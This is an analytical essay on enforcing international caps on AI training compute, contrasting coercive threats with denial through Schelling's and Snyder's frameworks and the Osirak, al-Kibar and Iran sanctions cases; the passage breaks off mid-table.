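# Coercive Threats and Denial in the Enforcement of International Limits on AI Training

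## How a coercive threat differs from denial

International limits on AI training are proposed agreements under which states would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Supporters want them because they fear systems that nobody knows how to control, or a race that leaves one country with a decisive advantage over the others. As with arms control, the parties would need some way to respond to cheating. They can coerce a cheater by threatening to hurt it until it gives in, or they can deny it the chips, electricity or data center it needs to cheat. An air strike on a data center could serve either purpose, and the targeted state might respond very differently depending on which one it thought was intended.

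Most proposals count computation because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to see and to withhold. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through many specialized chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard model in 2023, for roughly three months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute attractive to regulators: outsiders can detect large data centers, officials can count chips and operations, sellers can withhold a physical chip more easily than an algorithm that can be emailed, and a few firms dominate key steps of the supply chain. Governments have already written compute thresholds into rules. The European Union's AI Act puts extra requirements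 on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US export rule, since withdrawn, used a threshold of 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025).

Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, though. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy", and it is becoming less reliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and under 3 × 10²⁴ the year after. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which is mainly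 about other measures). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own can miss capable models and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. A treaty cap would therefore have to be lowered regularly, and the enforcer would be looking for smaller and smaller violations.

### What a threat demands, and how it works

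The vocabulary for enforcement comes from the Cold War, when the economist Thomas Schelling sorted threats by what they demand. A deterrent threat is meant to keep an adversary from starting something. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling used "compellence", for want of a better word, for a threat meant to make an adversary do something. In his example, a driver who parks across another's path can sit still, because the other driver has to decide whether to collide. To make the parked driver move, the other driver has to go so fast that he can no longer stop and only the parked driver can avert the crash. A deterrer can set up the threat and wait, while a compeller has to move first and usually has to keep up the pressure until the other side yields.

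Schelling added that a threat to make an opponent stop what he is already doing shares some features of compellence. This matters for AI because a large training run lasts weeks or months, and an enforcer may well discover it partway through. Compellence here covers any threat or pressure meant to make a state do something, or stop something it has begun, with a promise of relief if it complies.

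Five years earlier, the political scientist Glenn Snyder had drawn a different distinction, between punishment and denial. His *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) set out to bring deterrence and defense into one framework. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm that would outweigh its gains even if it succeeded. Deterrence by denial discourages the act by convincing the other side that it would fail. In Cold War Europe, the threat of American nuclear retaliation against Soviet cities was deterrence by punishment, and enough NATO troops and tanks to halt an invasion would have been deterrence by denial. NATO relied heavily on punishment, and Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* lists the credibility of the American threat among the alliance's main strategic problems.

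People often treat "deterrence versus compellence" and "punishment versus denial" as the same contrast, with compellence as the nasty option and denial as the mild one. They are separate questions. Schelling's is about what the enforcer wants, and Snyder's is about why the target would go along. Any answer to one can go with any answer to the other:

| | Deterrence: do not start | Compellence: stop, or undo it |
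|---|---|---|
| **Punishment: it will hurt** | The enforcer announces that it will freeze the foreign assets of any state that starts a training run above the cap. | The enforcer freezes the assets now and promises to release them once the state shuts down its run. |
| **Denial: it will fail** | Inspections and chip tracking convince a state that the enforcer would find a secret run and cut its power before it finished. | The enforcer withholds replacement chips from a run in progress until the state gives it up as hopeless. Deliveries resume when inspectors confirm the shutdown. |

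Physical prevention is not in the table because it demands nothing. It makes an act impossible whatever the other side decides, for example by seizing or destroying the chips. It is the AI enforcement equivalent of what Schelling called brute force, which means taking what you want instead of making someone hand it over. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, he observed that forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as armies, whereas hurting works only on someone who has something to lose and can change his behavior to avoid losing it. Physical prevention and deterrence by denial together make up denial-based enforcement. Both target the forbidden activity itself, and they reinforce each other, since a state that has seen an enforcer wreck one cluster has reason to expect the same for the next.

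Schelling argues that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. An enforcer with good enough bombers can destroy a data center it has found. But to get a government to file an honest list of the data centers the enforcer has not found, it has to make the government want to file one.

### A rule for when a state holds back

Some arithmetic makes clear what each kind of pressure changes. Take a state that is considering a forbidden training project. The project is worth V if it succeeds and costs K to attempt, and the enforcer has a chance q of blocking it, so the project alone offers (1 − q)V − K. The enforcer also threatens harm H. The state expects that harm with probability p if it proceeds and with probability r even if it complies, perhaps because the enforcer is vindictive, or misreads the evidence, or wants something else as well. Proceeding is therefore worth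 (1 − q)V − K − pH, and complying is worth −rH. The state proceeds if

(1 − q)V − K > (p − r)H.

The right-hand side is the force of the threat, and it depends on the gap between p and r. Harm that arrives either way influences nobody. Set K at 10 throughout, and for the threat use H = 80 and p = 0.8:

| Case | Project's worth, (1 − q)V − K | Force of the threat, (p − r)H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
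| V = 100, q = 0.5, r = 0 | 40 | 64 | Holds back |
| V = 100, q = 0.5, r = 0.4 | 40 | 32 | Proceeds |
| V = 100, q = 0.95, no threat | −5 | 0 | Holds back |
| V = 1,000, q = 0.95, no threat | 40 | 0 | Proceeds |
| V = 1,000, q = 0.95, r = 0 | 40 | 64 | Holds back |

The enforcer's threat is equally strong in the top two rows. The difference is that in the second, the state thinks it has a 40 percent chance of suffering even if it complies, which is enough to make it go ahead (the tipping point is r = 0.3). Schelling made the same point when he wrote that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the implicit promise "And if you stop I won't." Such a promise, when the target believes it, is called assurance. The long dispute over sanctions relief for Iran was largely about how likely Iran was to suffer even if it complied.

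Denial changes the other side of the inequality and doesn't require the enforcer to promise anything. At q = 0.95 the project isn't worth attempting, whether or not the state trusts the enforcer. But denial has to be very effective when the prize is large. To make the project not worthwhile, the enforcer needs to block 90% of attempts when V = 100 and 99% when V = 1,000. Many people who worry about advanced AI believe the prize is enormous, and a government that thinks its rival is about to get there first will add the harm of losing to V. The last row of the table supports combining the two approaches, because a moderate threat can make up for imperfect denial.

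Falling compute requirements lower both q and K, because a smaller run is easier to hide and cheaper. backslashN (2026), in a comment on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*), read Anthropic's disclosure this way and called it very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which seems right. If those still take 10²⁶ FLOP or more, q for the runs that matter may have fallen much less than one would infer from the headline number.

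The rule's probabilities are the target's beliefs, which the enforcer may not know. The rule also treats a government as one calculating person, which Schelling warned against. The officials who would suffer from a threat may have no say in the decision, and those who decide may lose everything if they yield.

### Why compelling is thought harder than deterring

Schelling gave several reasons for expecting compellence to be harder than deterrence. The compeller often has to start the harm in order to be believed, so it must choose a harm that it can endure until the pressure works. A tripwire can threaten a catastrophe because nothing happens if the threat succeeds. A demand not to cross a line can stand indefinitely, but a demand to go back needs a deadline that leaves enough time to comply without making compliance unnecessary. It also raises the question of how far to go back. The promise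 attached is harder to believe, because a state that retreats a mile has no proof that the enforcer will not demand another. Retreating is also visible, which makes it harder to save face. Nobody can show that the Soviet Union ever meant to invade Western Europe, so it lost no face by staying home, but it could hardly pretend that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

Some of this can be included in the rule. Suppose visible submission loses the target prestige worth S. Complying is then worth −rH − S, and in the table's top row any S above 24 makes the state proceed. A project under way is also harder to stop because money has already been spent on it. If the state has spent 8 of its 10, and the run is so far along that the enforcer has only a one-in-five chance of blocking it, continuing is worth 0.8 × 100 − 2 = 78. The threat worth 64 would have deterred the project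 at the start but no longer stops it.

For decades, nobody had suitable data to test whether compellence really fails more often. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, assembled 210 episodes in which a state explicitly demanded that another state materially change the status quo and backed the demand with a threat of military force. He excluded threats between states already at war, threats against rebels and other non-state groups, and cases in which a state seized something first and then told the owner to accept it. He coded whether the target complied in full, in part or not at all, and recorded separately whether the challenger took what it wanted by force. For example, he counts the Kuwait crisis as a failed threat followed by successful compulsion, because Saddam Hussein rejected the American demand to leave in 1990 and a US-led coalition then drove his army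 out.

Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 percent. Studies of deterrence have reported higher figures. Sechser cites Paul Huth's 59 percent for threats made to protect another country, and Vesna Danilovic's 50 percent for such threats among great powers. He rightly took the gap as only tentative support for the conventional view.

States do not issue threats at random. A government facing hopeless odds often gives way before anyone makes a formal demand, and a government confident in its deterrent may never see a challenge, so the easiest successes of both kinds of threat tend to be missing from the record. The recorded cases are therefore mostly hard ones, and there is no reason to think that this selection is equally strong for both kinds. Selection may also explain some odd patterns in Sechser's data. Challengers that outspent their targets on arms got full compliance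 36 percent of the time, against 60 percent for the rest. Nuclear powers facing non-nuclear states got it in only 6 of 33 cases. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) find a 30 percent success rate for nuclear compellence and argue that when both sides know each other's capabilities beforehand, they have already taken them into account in deciding whether to enter the crisis. Sechser has suggested another explanation, that a powerful challenger gives its target more reason to fear further demands. In the rule's terms, strength raises H but can also raise r.

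Success rates also depend on how cases are coded. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* adds compromise as a midpoint between success and failure, and reclassifying partial results changes any success rate. Sechser also included threats that may have been insincere. Some observers think the United States would have invaded Iraq in 2003 whatever Baghdad did. If so, the case is weak evidence about whether a threat would have worked had compliance been enough to prevent the invasion. Scholars even dispute which threats count as deterrence and which as compellence. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein objected that American threats over Taiwan in the 1950s, which their colleagues had classed as deterrence, looked like compellence from Beijing's point of view.

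Sechser's data provide little evidence about demands between the United States and China over AI limits, because only 20 of the 242 challenger–target pairs involve two major powers. Every threat in the data is military, so they provide no evidence about sanctions. Schelling's reasons for thinking compellence difficult are therefore more useful here than the 41 percent figure.

### Telling the two apart

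Officials rarely announce which kind of pressure they are applying, and they may not have decided. Schelling wrote that the difference between coercion and brute force lies as often in the intent as in the instrument. Prison was one of his examples. If the point is to keep criminals off the street, success means many people behind bars, and if the point is to frighten the rest, success means few. Four questions help to classify a measure that could be either:

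1. What does it hit? Denial goes after things the forbidden project needs, such as chips, power or the data center. Punishment can go after anything the target values.
2. Does it work without the target's consent? If the run stops even though the government remains defiant, the measure is physical prevention.
3. What demand is attached? A measure with no demand attached is not compellence, however much it hurts.
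4. What would end it? Coercive pressure ends, or is supposed to end, when the target complies. Prevention ends when the capability is gone or the enforcer no longer cares.

The American naval quarantine of Cuba in October 1962 combined prevention, deterrence and compellence. It was meant to block weapons shipments to the island and to deter ships from attempting them by threatening a confrontation with the Navy. But as Schelling pointed out, a blockade could not by itself remove the missiles already in Cuba. President Kennedy needed Soviet consent for that, so he used the quarantine to compel it, demanding the missiles' removal and offering to lift the quarantine once they were gone.

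Suppose an enforcer disables the substation that feeds an illegal training cluster. This is physical prevention, because the enforcer has demanded nothing and the run stops whether or not the government agrees, until engineers repair the substation. If the enforcer adds that it will disable another substation each week until the government admits inspectors, the campaign becomes compellence, although the damage on the first day is identical. If the next substations serve a city instead of a data center, it becomes compellence by punishment. Proposals to sabotage rival AI projects can shift between these categories without any change in the equipment used.

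Whether an action is coercion or denial also depends on whose decision is in question. Schelling noted that German bombs in 1940 were meant to terrify Londoners, but to Churchill they were a source of inefficiency because they made people late for work. Similarly, an enforcer that threatens to jail an AI company's engineers is coercing the engineers. If they all resign, the government that hired the company loses its workforce without having changed its mind, so the threat has worked as denial against the government.

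Classifying a measure as a coercive threat or as denial does not settle whether it is a good idea. An enforcement posture, the standing set of capabilities, threats and promises that a rival faces, has to be credible, stable and legible.

A posture is credible if the target believes the enforcer both can and will act. With punishment, the target more often doubts that the enforcer will act. An enforcer may be able to wreck a rival's economy, but the rival may doubt that it would accept the damage to its own. Denial more often lacks credibility because the target doubts that the enforcer can find the project and stop it. Visible preparations seem to help with both problems. In Sechser's data, threats accompanied by a show of force succeeded half the time, while threats without one succeeded in 6 of 48 cases. This comparison also has the selection problem, because governments probably mobilize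 when they care most.

A posture is stable if it gives neither side a strong reason to strike first, to race, or to break out of the agreement in a crisis. Schelling described how deterrence can defeat itself when an enemy believes an attack is coming anyway, because the enemy then has more incentive to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner. Denial creates a similar incentive, since a state that expects to lose its chips soon has a strong reason to use them while it still can.

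A posture is legible if a rival can work out from observation what the enforcer is enforcing, what triggers action and what would end it. Schelling thought that connecting the pressure to the demand helped. If the Soviets harassed airliners in the air corridor to Berlin, everyone would understand that the issue was the corridor. If they harassed the same airline over the Pacific and said it was about Berlin, the airline might wonder what they would ask for next. By that reasoning, cutting power to a cluster that breaks the cap is easier to interpret than a tariff on cars. In compellence, however, legibility has a drawback. When the Johnson administration began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, the press criticized it for leaving its aims unclear. Schelling saw a possible advantage in the vagueness, because the more precisely the world knows what a government has been told to do, the more humiliating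 it is to comply.

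## Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq outside Baghdad. The attack lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel believed that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, would use the reactor to make atomic bombs. He still had none ten years later, when a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Since then, supporters of preventive strikes have cited Osirak as proof that destroying a facility can stop a program. But several scholars who have studied the Iraqi side think the raid made Saddam try harder to build a bomb.

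### What the reactor could have made

A reactor makes plutonium, one of the two usual bomb materials, when uranium inside it absorbs spare neutrons, and Osirak had few of these. Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* recounts that Iraq had asked France for a different type of reactor, which could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France refused and sold it Osirak instead. Saddam still publicly called the purchase the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon in 1975.

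Reiter collected estimates of Osirak's yearly output that differ by a factor of eight. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms as a significant amount. The last column shows how long Osirak would have taken to produce that much at each estimated rate.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
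| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |

Iraq would also have had to get past the inspectors. Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council at its *2288th Meeting* (1981) that Iraq could make as much as 8 kilograms of plutonium a year only by surrounding the reactor core with a blanket of natural or depleted uranium, which an inspector would notice just by looking. French technicians were due to stay on site until 1989. According to Reiter, making one bomb's worth would have meant moving radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times in front of these technicians, and France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as it grew suspicious.

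The inspections had gaps. IAEA staff came every two weeks at most, and in 1980 Iraq kept them out for several months, saying an Iranian air raid had made the site unsafe. France had also delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as fuel. This was roughly half of what a bomb needs by Reiter's figures, and it could be used in one without running the reactor. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, notes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that Iraq tried and failed to turn its French fuel into a weapon shortly before the 1991 war. The raid therefore closed a slow and closely watched route to the bomb but left the French uranium in place.

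### Prevention first, a threat afterwards

By the four tests for telling coercion from denial, the raid was physical prevention. It hit something the suspected project needed, it worked without Iraq's consent, and it came with no demand, so Iraq could not have averted it that week by giving in. Israel had tried coercion earlier, mostly on Iraq's suppliers, but the project continued. Ramberg describes threats and bombings aimed at French and Italian companies after Israel failed to talk France out of the sale. Saboteurs also blew up reactor parts in a French port in 1979, and Israel was probably behind the killing of three scientists.

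The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) said that the reactor was meant to produce bombs for use against Israel. It explained the timing by saying that the government had heard Osirak would start up in July or September, after which bombing it would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. Such a deadline makes an enforcement posture unstable, because the enforcer has to strike early or lose the option, whether or not it has enough evidence.

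Israel made its threat after the raid. "We shall not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction," Prime Minister Menachem Begin told reporters two days after the attack, and a week later he said on American television that the attack would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) dates the Begin doctrine to this decision. The doctrine is deterrence by denial, since Begin was warning enemies that Israel would destroy whatever they built. The threat is also very credible, because Israel had just carried out such an attack and did so again in Syria in 2007 and in Iran in 2025.

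Israel may not have planned to announce the raid. In a June 8 cable, the US State Department (1981) reported that an Israeli deputy defense minister had said Israel would wait for questions and then play the raid down, and that Begin would issue a statement only if Iraq announced the attack first.

The doctrine offers little assurance to states that comply. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections. The inspectors had found nothing missing, but Israel bombed the reactor anyway. Another government could reasonably conclude from this that opening its reactors to inspection would not keep them safe. In the rule for when a state holds back, this means that r, the chance of suffering harm even after complying, is high.

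### The Security Council's reply and the law

Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487* (1981). The resolution strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to refrain from further such acts "or threats thereof", which covers Begin's promise about the future as well as the bombing. It described the attack as a serious threat to the whole IAEA inspection system, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and asked Israel, which had never joined the NPT, to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors.

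The Security Council imposed no sanctions. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the Council that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy but that the American commitment to Israel was as strong as before. An enforcer considering a later strike would have learned that a powerful ally can limit the penalties.

The legal argument is about how near a danger must be to justify self-defense. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other but preserves their right to defend themselves against armed attack. Begin called the raid "anticipatory self-defense at its best". Its defenders have argued that it was preemptive, meaning that it headed off an imminent attack, and therefore lawful. That argument is weak because the reactor was not yet operating and Iraq had no bomb. Most people would call the raid preventive, meaning that it was aimed at a danger still some years away. According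 to the handbook series Country Studies, critics held that states in general reject even anticipatory self-defense. A government that bombed a data center over a model that had not finished training would face the same objection, perhaps in a stronger form, because experts disagree about whether such a model would be dangerous at all.

### Whether the raid worked

The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) quotes a State Department intelligence assessment from August 1981, soon after the attack, which judged that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in getting a nuclear weapon.

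Better evidence came after the American invasion of 2003, when researchers could read captured Iraqi records and talk to the scientists. For *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used several new Iraqi sources and interviewed Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who came to run the program. She described Iraq's effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". Saddam had told his aides that he wanted a bomb, but nobody had set up a program to build one. She concluded that the raid triggered a covert weapons program but forced it onto a harder and slower technical route.

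Jafar had been in prison since about 1979. In September 1981 Saddam brought him back to work and, by Reiter's account, told him that Iraq could not hold off the Israelis "without something to deter them with". Reiter reports that the nuclear program grew after the attack from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He gives no dates for those figures, and other events of the 1980s, including the long war with Iran, may also have contributed to the growth. But Jeffrey Fields writes in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that the program progressed fitfully until 1987, and the official American report quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2005) describes Iraq as pursuing secret enrichment only "by the mid-1980s".

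The evidence that Iraq's nuclear program became more secret after the attack is stronger than the evidence that it grew. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while Iraq worked elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their facilities, mask the heat from them, and build walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the structure standing. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, the other bomb material, which it could make in centrifuges at several sites. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994.

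Iraqi scientists have an obvious motive for saying that Israel made them do it, and one of them, Imad Khadduri, claims that there was no weapons program whatever before the raid. Reiter thinks this is probably an overstatement. But Khidhir Hamza, a defector with little reason to make excuses for Saddam, also called the raid a mistake, because it freed Saddam from his problems with the treaty. (Hamza is a poor witness on his own. Saddam's son-in-law called him a professional liar.)

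Reiter thinks the best argument on the other side comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who pointed out in 2004 that Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Losing Osirak had pushed Iraq into uranium enrichment, where shortages and engineering problems delayed it. If Saddam had had a nuclear weapon when he conquered Kuwait, the coalition might not have forced him out. By this reasoning, even a temporary delay was very valuable.

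Reiter replied that Tamsett had put the reactor's output at 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate, and that the French would have cut off the fuel long before Iraq had enough plutonium. By 1991, Iraqi scientists had also not solved the design of the bomb, including the explosive lenses that compress the core, which a plutonium bomb would also have needed. Iraq would also have had to build and run a plant to extract the plutonium, according to a 2006 article by Richard Betts, excerpted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011).

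Reiter's argument is stronger than Tamsett's, though it relies heavily on inspectors and technicians. The French technicians were free to leave in 1989, and the IAEA missed Iraq's entire enrichment program. A more modest case for the raid than Tamsett's is that destroying Osirak deprived Iraq of training. Braut-Hegghammer writes in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq meant to learn from Osirak so that it could later run a bigger reactor without inspectors.

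Any delay the raid did cause was useful only because Saddam later invaded Kuwait, for reasons unrelated to Israel, and lost. Even then, coalition bombers missed large parts of the enrichment program because they did not know where it was, and inspectors had to find it and dismantle it on the ground.

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that caused a delay came well before the target was close to a weapon, when an attack is also hardest to justify legally. There are few cases to study. Braut-Hegghammer's brief counts only three attacks aimed narrowly at a nuclear program outside a general bombing campaign, one of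 them on a heavy water plant in Norway during the Second World War. Carpenter and Grufman (2011) report in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* that Braut-Hegghammer considers Iraq's circumstances unique and warns against using them to predict the next case.

### Why a successful strike can leave the target more willing

A strike can change the chance of being blocked (q), the prize (V) and the cost (K), and the rule for when a state holds back helps to separate these effects. The example here uses invented numbers and leaves threats aside. It starts with a state that inspectors watch closely and that is indifferent between cheating and holding back.

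| Situation | q | V | K | Project's worth, (1 − q)V − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Rebuilding costs three times as much | 0.9 | 100 | 30 | −20 |
| The state also wants the weapon more | 0.9 | 150 | 30 | −15 |
| It wants it no more than before, but hides the work | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| It wants it more and hides the work | 0.5 | 150 | 30 | 45 |

In this example, a strike would succeed if it only made the work harder. It would still succeed if it also strengthened the motive, but not if it also moved the work out of sight. With other numbers, the motive could matter more. Discussions of Osirak tend to focus on Saddam's anger, but the loss of the people who were watching him may have mattered at least as much.

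### The quiet strike on Syria

On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, with North Korean help, at a desert site called al-Kibar. This time Israel kept the news out of its own press for seven months and did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. Syria denied that it had lost a reactor. Hardly any government complained, and nobody has found evidence that Syria started again.

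Israel's silence probably helps to explain why Syria did not hit back. President Bashar al-Assad could pretend that nothing much had happened, so he did not have to choose between war and public humiliation. It is harder to see how silence would have stopped him from rebuilding. Saddam wanted a deterrent because Israel could bomb Iraq whenever it liked, and Assad had learned that Israel could do the same to Syria, even though Israel did not announce the strike.

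Syria's civil war began in 2011, so it cannot explain why Syria made no known attempt to rebuild in the first three and a half years after Israel's 2007 strike on its reactor. Those years are still only weak evidence that the strike worked. At the end of 1984, three and a half years after the Osirak raid, inspectors did not know what Saddam was doing either, and a reasonable observer would have called that raid a success. From 2011 on, the Syrian government had little capacity to build a secret reactor.

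The state of the program is a more convincing explanation. Ramberg argues that bombing can end a country's nuclear ambitions if it lacks the scientists to rebuild, and Syria had depended on North Korea. Braut-Hegghammer argues similarly that beginners may find the cost of a second attempt too high and foreign suppliers unwilling to help. States that have mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and more people in them have a stake in doing so. Yet Iraq in 1981 was also a beginner with a foreign-built reactor, and it continued its program. It had hundreds of nuclear scientists and a ruler willing to spend heavily on them. A less discussed difference is that Syria had hidden al-Kibar from the start, so there were no inspections there for Israel's bombing to disrupt. With two cases and this many differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

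Secret enforcement would work badly for an agreement on AI training. It lets the target save face, but other states can't tell which rule the enforcer was applying, or whether it was applying one at all.

### How far a data center resembles a reactor

A large AI data center is much like Osirak as a bombing target. It is a big, fixed building that takes a long time to construct, and it needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Data centers became deliberate targets in the wars of 2026.

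The resemblance may not last, because better algorithms could shrink the hardware that training requires. A three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 30,000 chips, which draw about 42 megawatts at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the server and cooling. If algorithms go on improving sixfold a year, the same result will take 5,000 chips and 7 megawatts after one year, and some 830 chips and a little over 1 megawatt after two. That last system would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Iraq spent most of a decade moving its program out of sight, but an AI project might be able to hide just by waiting for algorithms to improve.

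A data center is also easier to replace than a reactor, at least for a country that can get the chips. France decided not to rebuild Osirak, and that refusal probably did as much as the bombs to close off Iraq's plutonium route. Iraq tried to design its own reactor in secret from 1985 but never got beyond paper studies. Chips are mass-produced and have many buyers, and a government that expects an attack can move them by truck, which is impossible with a reactor. How long a strike sets back an AI project would therefore depend largely on who controls the supply of chips.

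An AI model can be duplicated, unlike the plutonium Iraq might have produced at Osirak. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so if they lose the data center, they can resume from the last copy on other machines. Once training is finished, anyone with access can copy the model elsewhere, and bombing the data center no longer gets rid of it. Israel felt it had to act before the reactor became radioactive. An enforcer would feel similar pressure to act before a training run ended, possibly before it was sure what the run was for.

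Osirak had a civilian purpose, but losing it inconvenienced few people outside Iraqi science. A data center that trains a forbidden model may also handle hospital records and card payments, and it looks the same from the air whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors at Osirak could have seen a uranium blanket around the core. In a data center, they would need access to the machines and records of their activity, which a government that has just been bombed is unlikely to grant. It might instead let inspectors keep visiting and show them the ruins, as Iraq did.

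## Sanctions on Iran and the 2015 nuclear deal

Unlike Israel's attack on Osirak, the sanctions that governments imposed on Iran from 2006 onward came with a demand. Iran was to stop enriching uranium, and the sanctions would end when it did. In 2015 the governments settled for strict limits on enrichment instead, and Iran kept to them. The United States reimposed its sanctions three years later anyway. Iran is therefore a test of both the threat of sanctions and the promise to lift them in return for compliance.

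### Supply bans and economic pressure

The dispute began in 2002, when an exile group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said it wanted fuel for power stations. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material by enriching the uranium further, so nobody could tell Iran's purpose from the equipment. In 2006 the IAEA referred Iran to the UN Security Council, which passed a series of resolutions.

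People call all the measures that followed "sanctions", but they were of two kinds. A country that refuses to sell Iran centrifuge parts is practicing denial, because Iran needs the parts to enrich. A country that refuses to buy Iran's oil is practicing coercion, because Iran can enrich without selling oil and has to decide whether enrichment is worth the loss. The main resolutions contained some of each:

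| Resolution | What the Council did | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1696 (July 2006) | Demanded that Iran suspend enrichment | A demand, with no penalty yet |
| 1737 (December 2006) | Banned supplies for enrichment and for missiles able to carry nuclear weapons; froze some assets | Denial |
| 1747 (March 2007) | Banned Iranian arms exports; froze more assets | Coercion |
| 1803 (March 2008) | Extended the supply bans to more goods with both civilian and nuclear uses | Denial |
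| 1929 (June 2010) | Banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran; urged caution toward its banks and shipping | Both |

The arms bans were a form of coercion, although they resemble denial because they restricted Iran's access to weapons such as tanks. The Congressional Research Service, in *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), notes that these restrictions had no direct connection to the nuclear program and were part of an American-led effort to press Iran into obeying the Security Council.

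The heaviest pressure came from outside the UN. The United States had traded little with Iran since the 1979 revolution, so it turned to secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with the target. In 2010 Congress threatened to shut foreign banks out of the American financial system if they did significant business with blacklisted Iranian banks, and at the end of 2011 it extended the threat to banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and insuring the tankers that carried it. SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging network banks use for international payments, disconnected the Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned.

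Iran's oil exports fell steeply, its currency lost much of its value and the economy went into recession. The government could still afford its centrifuges, which cost little compared with the lost oil revenue. The losses could therefore affect the program only by making the government willing to limit it.

### What the 2015 deal exchanged

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It accepted limits on how many centrifuges it ran, how far it enriched uranium and how much enriched uranium it kept. It also gave inspectors access to the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. In return, the Security Council ended its earlier resolutions, and the United States and the EU lifted their oil and banking sanctions. Iran could still be denied goods with possible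 nuclear uses. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*, sales of these goods had to go through a procurement channel, where a commission set up under the deal reviewed each request.

Negotiators designed the limits to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. Breakout time, the time a state needs to get what a limit was meant to prevent once it decides to cheat, depends on all three limits together. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). To turn a mass F of uranium into a mass P of purer product and a mass T of leftovers takes

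P·v(x_P) + T·v(x_T) − F·v(x_F), where v(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and each x is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs use. The next table applies this to 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, roughly one bomb's worth, in an imaginary plant that performs 5,000 SWU a year. The leftovers have purities of 0.3, 0.7, 5 and 20 percent in the four rows.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time |
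|---|---|---|---|
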